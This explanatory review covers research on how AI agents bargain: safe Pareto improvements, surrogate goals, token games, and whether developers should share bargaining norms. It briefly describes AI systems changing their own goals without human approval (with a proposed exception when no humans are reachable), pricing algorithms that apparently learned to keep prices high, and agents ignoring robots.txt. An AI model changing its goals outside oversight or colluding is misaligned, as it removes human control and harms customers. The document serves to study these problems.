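DiGiovanni's agenda acknowledges a flaw in the published version. The program offers the fallback to any partner that uses the same kind of program, so a partner has little to lose by bargaining harder. In the machine-hours example, B would get 48 points by conceding. Insisting would get it 80 if A gave way and 48 otherwise. The solution seems to be to offer the fallback only to partners that don't raise their demands, but the researchers haven't yet formally confirmed that this works.

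The same change would support the assumption about punishment, because a partner that bargained harder would lose the fallback. But DiGiovanni notes that agents may not inspect each other that closely. If B only checks whether its partner uses such arrangements at all, B might bargain harder against every partner that does.

The proof also assumes that each side can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Companies negotiating through AI agents may not be willing or able to reveal that much. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might require less disclosure, since a partner may only have to verify that a developer has changed the agent's goals. According to unpublished work that he says still needs checking, the proof may not need to assume that both sides commit at the same time.

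### Demands that don't depend on the arrangement

DiGiovanni's agenda discusses two ways to state that taking part shouldn't make an agent more demanding. Participation independence means an agent's demands are the same whether or not its partner takes part. Foreknowledge independence means those demands also match what the agent would have demanded if it had known from the start that its partner wouldn't take part.

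Suppose B's developer expects most partners to accept the less harmful substitute, so it builds B to claim 80 hours from everyone. If it had expected partners to refuse, it would have had B claim 48. B satisfies participation independence because it claims 80 whatever A decides, so A loses nothing by taking part. But B violates foreknowledge independence because its claim depends on what its developer expected. If A doesn't take part, the two have a dispute in which each loses 100. Without the prospect of a substitute, B would have claimed 48 hours and A 72, and they would have reached a deal.

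Participation independence and the assumptions DiGiovanni and colleagues make about beliefs are enough for their result. It is less clear whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, though some researchers consider it important. If it is, the order of decisions matters. An agent that already has a surrogate goal when it sets its demands will care about threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands modest. A developer that sets the demands before giving the agent a surrogate goal, knowing that later threats will be harmless, has no such reason.

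### Promises that others can check

Changes to an agent's goals are hard to prove to outsiders, and they aren't possible when people make the decisions themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for improvements that rely only on promises others can check by observing what happens. For example, the parties could promise not to take certain actions. Deciding whether any such promise improves a given game is computationally hard.

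Their other main method is a token game, in which players choose among meaningless moves and then jointly carry out the outcome they assigned in advance to that combination of moves. In their example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each would claim the disputed part by announcement or with its navy.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
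|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2. This only rescales each country's payoffs, so the countries should make the same choices as they would by default. No outcome is worse for either country than the corresponding default outcome. The paper lists a payoff of −5.5 when both send their navies, but the formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve on average by choosing the first or last default outcome with equal probability.

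The extra gain comes from both countries claiming the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement. The payoffs are then 8 and −1, for a total of 7 instead of 5. Neither country would normally do this on its own, because claiming only the disputed part is always better for it.

A token game can't help A and B. Their two proposed deals, (144, 48) and (80, 80), are already Pareto-optimal, so a token game would have to leave them unchanged. Each agent's payoff differs between the two deals, and a rescaling that preserves two different payoffs of an agent preserves all of them. A clash would therefore still mean a loss of 100. Reducing the loss to 20 creates a different game, so the agents would need a separate commitment to keep their demands the same.

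*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) allows the players to pay each other. This would help A and B a great deal if one point is worth the same to both. A could run the machine for all 120 hours, earn 240 points and pay B between 80 and 96 of them. A would keep at least 144 and B would get at least 80, which is what each asked for. They would still have to divide the remaining 16 points, and their developers might claim more if they knew in advance that payments were possible.

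In one version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Payments aren't enough here because every outcome except the crash already has the highest total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players choose their moves in a token game but always carry out an outcome worth 6 in total. If both choose to dare, each still ends up with −9, and the remaining 24 points go to an outsider who bought the right to them beforehand.

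If each player dares one time in six, as in the random equilibrium, this right is worth two thirds of a point on average. The players share the price, which raises their average combined payoff from about 5.3 to 6. Daring is as dangerous for each player as before, so neither has a reason to bargain harder. But the buyer must have no influence on how they play, and the players must not be able to learn anything about each other's plans from the price.

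To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each of seven sizes. Token games with payments improved more of these games than earlier methods did, and by larger amounts. However, payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one improvement, because they could also use payments to shift the gains between them.

### Commitments that could rule these arrangements out

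DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone pushing them to, but he worries that earlier decisions could make this impossible. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has too. They could promise to back down if their demands clash, but each might fear that the other would exploit the promise.

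Forbidding an AI system to change its goals without human approval, as a developer might do to guard against misalignment, could have the same effect. In DiGiovanni's extreme example, a war between AI systems has wiped out humanity, so nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. The risk seems to depend on how reliably the system can tell a surrogate goal from other goal changes.

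The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these arrangements, and whether they can recognise a safe Pareto improvement after reading a definition. In April 2026, DiGiovanni's impression was that models mostly reasoned poorly about the subject, even with substantial background material, though they helped with some tasks. He expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much researchers can learn about later models by testing current ones.

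## Whether AI developers should agree on shared bargaining norms

Safe Pareto improvements make a clash between agents less harmful but leave them disagreeing about what is fair. Developers could try to prevent the clash by agreeing, before deployment, on how their agents will divide a gain. Torges argues that developers are better placed to do this than the agents themselves, though he doesn't expect developers to manage it by default. No AI developer seems to have published a rule for how its agents should divide a gain when they negotiate for a user, so the arguments on both sides are still mostly theoretical.

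### Why developers might agree where their agents can't

Torges expects mismatched bargaining norms to be more likely when two companies develop their agents separately, because neither agent has had to reach deals with the other in training.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment in which AI agents trained on different conventions often failed to coordinate. One copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on US driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, and the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The researchers deliberately chose opposite conventions, so the result doesn't show how often separate companies would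 produce them. The agents also had no conflict of interest, since neither gains from one side of the road, whereas in a bargaining problem each would have a reason to stick to its own convention.

Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue that making agents obedient or highly intelligent would not be enough to solve the problem. The American and Soviet governments both considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe and still came close to one. In his view, a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed too, because bargaining skill doesn't determine which of several good deals two parties should settle on. Leaving the choice of rule to the agents leads to the regress, and training may have given them fixed preferences by then.

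Developers have some advantages. They know that conflict would be costly but know much less about which arrangement would favour them. Torges also expects human negotiators to care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning a somewhat larger share, and to benefit from a common evolutionary history and an increasingly shared culture. He quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued in 1989 that negotiators who know every efficient outcome hold out for the one that suits them best, while those who don't have to explore the options together. The second group may settle for a worse deal than was possible, but they are less likely to end in a stalemate.

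How far ignorance helps depends on what each developer sells. Suppose two developers must choose between the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and equal gains for all future disputes like the one over the machine hours. If each expects its agents to be in A's position half the time, both prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky. If one expects to be in A's position 90% of the time, it still prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky. The other, in A's position only 10% of the time, expects about 58 points under that rule and prefers equal gains, which gives 80 in either position. They disagree once either expects to be in A's position more than two thirds of the time. A company whose general assistant serves buyers and sellers alike probably stays below that limit, but one that builds agents only for corporate buyers may not.

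### What developers could agree on

The most direct option is a shared default rule, such as the Nash solution, together with a way to identify and punish departures from it. Torges doubts that developers can agree on such a rule directly with current methods, because a trained agent's rule may exist only implicitly in its behaviour. A default rule would also need honest reports from the agents. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, B would get 60 hours instead of 48 by pretending it could use all 120. Torges mentions collaborative game specification, in which the agents report how they see the situation, an agreed method combines their reports, and an agreed rule picks the outcome.

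Developers could instead share the things that shape an agent's behaviour, such as rewards, training environments, instructions for the people who approve or reject its conduct during training, and written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They would still have to test the results. Similar training doesn't guarantee similar norms, since agents trained with the same algorithm clashed in the concert game.

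Developers could work toward shared bargaining norms by letting their agents interact before release, in joint training environments or tournaments. Regulators could also require each new system to pass tests against existing ones in an isolated environment. Later developers would then have to adapt their systems to earlier ones. Torges warns that companies might race to deploy first to set the norms.

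All developers could also use the same bargaining module, perhaps one built by a third party. Torges thinks companies might adopt it simply because it performs well. A shared module would remove the mismatch, but a fault in it would affect every agent that used it. Hammond and colleagues warn of a similar danger when a few models make decisions for very many agents, which could then all react to the same signal in the same way.

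Finally, the developers could build a single joint system, through anything from a shared engineering project to a full merger, so that their agents would never have to bargain with each other. Torges prefers this option from an altruistic point of view because it is harder to back out of and would also reduce racing. But the developers would still have to bargain over ownership shares or how to weigh their goals. They would have to settle this completely, whereas developers who only want compatible agents could agree on some features and leave others open.

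Torges expects the costs of running a joint organisation to push most developers towards compatible systems. He knows of no case in which rivals merged or built one system purely to solve a coordination problem. Rivals normally agree on standards instead. He thinks a joint system is likely only if there are few developers, they are private, and they take the stakes seriously.

A developer acting alone could build an agent that accepts any efficient deal. Torges rejects this because others could exploit the agent so easily that no developer would want it.

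### A model of the developers' own choice

To see whether AI developers would coordinate by default, Torges imagines two who both understand the problem, can solve it, and can coordinate with almost no effort or money. They still prefer different arrangements, so they face the same choice as the two concertgoers. The result depends on the order in which they move.

| Order of moves | Closest real situation | Result |
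|---|---|---|
| One after the other | One developer is clearly ahead | The follower adopts the leader's arrangement |
| At the same time | A close race | They may or may not match |
| Repeatedly | Successive releases of improved systems | A match tends to last, but each may hold out for better terms |

Since the follower adopts the leader's rule, A's developer gets 144 points by moving first and 80 by following. B's developer gets 80 by moving first and 48 by following, so both have a reason to hurry. A commitment that the other side can verify would make the choice sequential instead of simultaneous. But if both commit before seeing what the other has done, they are stuck with incompatible rules.

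With repeated releases, a developer can benefit from holding out. If A's developer refuses to match for one round, it gives up the 80 points it could have had by conceding. If B's developer then switches, A gains 64 points in every later round, which more than makes up for the loss after two rounds. B's developer would lose 48 points by holding out and gain 32 in each later round if A's developer switched, so it would also come out ahead after two rounds. Both could reason this way and wait for the other to switch.

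Torges concludes that coordination is close to guaranteed only if one developer is clearly ahead. A developer that far ahead may gain a decisive advantage anyway, so compatibility would matter less. In a close race, where several powerful systems would have to get along, the model makes no prediction. Coordination is more likely if developers can't tell who would gain from a given arrangement. They then only have to pick the same one, and talking should be enough, provided they are aware of the problem and can communicate easily.

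In the model, developers who have chosen the same norms need no enforcement to keep their agreement, but Torges admits that real agreements are less stable. A change of leadership could alter how much a company values the agreement, and a company might back out when it has to bear the costs of implementing it. The model also assumes that both developers already know about the problem, though reaching that point may be the hardest step.

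### Who would lose under a default, and who could ignore it

Any default rule favours someone. In the machine-hours example, the four rules give B anywhere from 0 to 80 hours. Societies also differ on what counts as a fair offer, and a few companies would be choosing for everyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) acknowledges a related limitation, that it was drafted in English by contributors from only some parts of the world. It adds that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI. Those people could still end up negotiating with an AI system.

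The usual reply is that a clash would be worse for everyone than an unwelcome default. This holds for the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions, which leave both agents well above 0, but not for the utilitarian rule, which leaves B with nothing. The reply therefore supports only defaults that give each side a real share.

Letting each country or user choose a different default would respect these differences, but the mismatch would return whenever two agents with different defaults met, as it did between the American and Indian drivers. Developers could instead allow departures from a shared default only when both sides ask for them. This would keep agents compatible, but the side the default favours would have little reason to agree to a change.

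When an agent ignores the default, its partner can only refuse its demands and lose the deal, or give in and reward it. Developers would therefore also have to agree on how their agents respond in such cases, and graded concessions are one option.

An agent would also have to recognise which partners follow the default. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers, which would let them build reputations. They also mention cryptographic methods that could prove which model produced an output, since knowing who owns an agent doesn't reveal how it will bargain. According to Casper and Mindermann, the industry has converged most on credentials that identify agents, but compliance is uneven. Some popular agents ignore robots.txt, the file listing pages a website wants automated visitors to avoid.

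Hammond and colleagues are sceptical of remedies that require every agent to use the same learning algorithm or to have its objectives changed, because independent, self-interested companies are unlikely to comply. Companies have more reason to follow a bargaining norm, because an agent that departs from an established division of the machine hours usually just loses the deal. The objection is stronger while few companies have adopted the norm, since following it then brings little benefit.

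### Whether a shared norm would amount to price fixing

Companies that agree on how their agents will negotiate may in effect be agreeing on prices. Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, typically at the expense of a third party. Torges lists as an open question what limits antitrust law would place on coordination between developers.

The worry is justified when agents ignore rival suppliers in working out the gain to be split. Suppose two suppliers can each provide a service at a cost of 40 to a customer who values it at 60. If both suppliers' agents follow a norm of splitting the gain of 20 evenly, both quote 50. Competition would normally push the price down towards 40, so the norm harms the customer.

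The result changes if each agent treats the rival's quote as what the customer gets without a deal. When the rival quotes 50, only the gain between 40 and 50 is left to split, so the agent quotes 45. The rival answers with 42.5, and the price keeps falling towards 40. The same norm can suppress or preserve competition, depending on how it defines the disagreement point. A default would have to specify that point, and competition authorities might still object to rivals writing it together.

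Avoiding an agreement doesn't rule out collusion either. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that began using adaptive pricing algorithms around 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition, which suggests the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. Existing law may not cover cases where it is hard to show that anyone intended to collude.

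### Whether compatibility would come about anyway

Developers might not need to agree on shared norms. If two companies' agents bargain badly with each other, the companies might adjust later versions until the agents work well together, even if nobody understands what went wrong. Torges thinks this depends on how fast and how continuously AI develops. Such adjustment seems plausible for everyday purchases, where agents meet often and a failed deal does little harm. It is much less plausible for rare, very high-stakes disputes, because companies would have few failures to learn from and might not survive the first one.

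The agents may also already be similar enough to bargain successfully without agreed norms. Pairs of different language models have so far failed no more often than copies of the same model, which weakens the case for urgent action. But the concert-game experiments are a reason not to rely on similarity.

Companies might build a joint system for reasons unrelated to bargaining. NASA couldn't raise enough money at home for the International Space Station, and no single European country could afford the particle physics facilities at CERN. Torges thinks a shortage of specialised researchers could likewise bring two AI developers together, though some developers would probably not join.

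Market pressure could also produce a shared norm if smaller companies adapt to the largest one. This would be the sequential version of Torges's model, in which the leader decides the norm. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, warn that if the technical standards for agents don't address how they bargain, whatever the agents happen to do will become standard practice. Agents could therefore well become compatible without an agreement, but nobody would have chosen the norm for its merits.

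### The risk of fixing a bad rule early

The ignorance that makes it easier for developers to agree also makes it harder for them to choose well. Torges accepts that they might choose an arrangement that forgoes large gains. A rule that looks harmless in small trades could also work badly in situations developers didn't foresee. Hammond and colleagues see a similar danger in commitments that agents can't revise, and call for research on agents that can renegotiate them fairly and openly when circumstances change.

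An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad rule. But by the time the rule expired, the developers would know much more about who gains from it, and renewing it would be an ordinary bargaining problem. Torges's argument from ignorance therefore favours a lasting rule. A compromise might be to keep the old rule in force until all sides accept a replacement. A failure to agree would then never result in a clash, but whoever benefits from a bad rule could block its replacement.

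DiGiovanni plans to make a more modest request, asking AI companies to avoid early commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. Companies could do this without agreeing on what is fair, so the objections about favouritism mostly don't apply.

### What existed in 2026

The standards that AI agents use to communicate don't include a bargaining norm. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google announced Agent2Agent in April 2025 to let agents find one another and delegate tasks. Agent2Agent defines message formats, the stages of a task and the "cards" on which agents list their capabilities. Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organisations had adopted it by 2026, but point out that neither protocol ensures that a negotiation is efficient, fair or hard to manipulate.

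Casper and Mindermann say that dealings between organisations increasingly depend on both protocols and a third, the Agent Payments Protocol. They consider the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour less mature than these protocols.

Albayaydh and Zhao propose a layer that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation procedure before the other agent receives it. In trials with 30 negotiations per condition, two language models reached agreement about 97% and 93% of the time when they negotiated freely, and every time when they followed a structured procedure. The difference was one failed negotiation for one model and two for the other, so it is weak evidence that structure prevents breakdowns. Checking the messages also made outcomes less variable.

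In an auction whose rules make honest bidding the best strategy, one of the two models bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, though its bids were close to its true value. Agents from different companies may therefore respond differently to a shared procedure. A third task, in which three parties had to divide resources, succeeded only 4.2% of the time and was reported as a failure.

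A checking layer can also introduce a norm that nobody has debated. Albayaydh and Zhao measure efficiency by the total value to all agents, which would give the utilitarian division of the machine hours a score of 100%, Kalai-Smorodinsky 80% and equal gains 67%. The utilitarian division would even pass their test that no agent does worse than with no deal, because B gets 0 points with or without one. If a widely used protocol included a layer like this, the layer's scoring formula could become a default rule.

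Hammond and colleagues discuss bargaining solutions as one way to choose among equilibria, but they don't recommend any particular one, and they note that the idea of a single right equilibrium is contentious. They point out that developers still test their systems in isolation, and recommend evaluating them together with varied counterparts, because an agent trained against too narrow a range of negotiators could be dangerously overconfident when the stakes are high. They also expect companies to do too little about such risks by themselves, and suggest that governments fund research and set up prizes and infrastructure for it.

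The Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats common protocols as a shared interest of companies because they work only if the whole industry adopts them. It also lists mediation and contracting mechanisms for agents, and "Model Specification Institutions" that would give guidance on which AI behaviour is acceptable. Such an institution would be a natural place to discuss bargaining norms, though the document doesn't propose any. It warns that companies may not converge on common standards or respect them.

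Its companion report on AI agents adds that testing how agents interact may require several developers to cooperate, which commercial secrecy makes harder. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, already lists deadlock from conflicts between agents as a threat. There is a small precedent for shared testing in Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one AI agent builds realistic test situations for another. Petri was part of a joint evaluation with OpenAI, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in its own tests. Those tests covered undesirable behaviour in individual systems, but developers could presumably extend them to negotiations between their agents.
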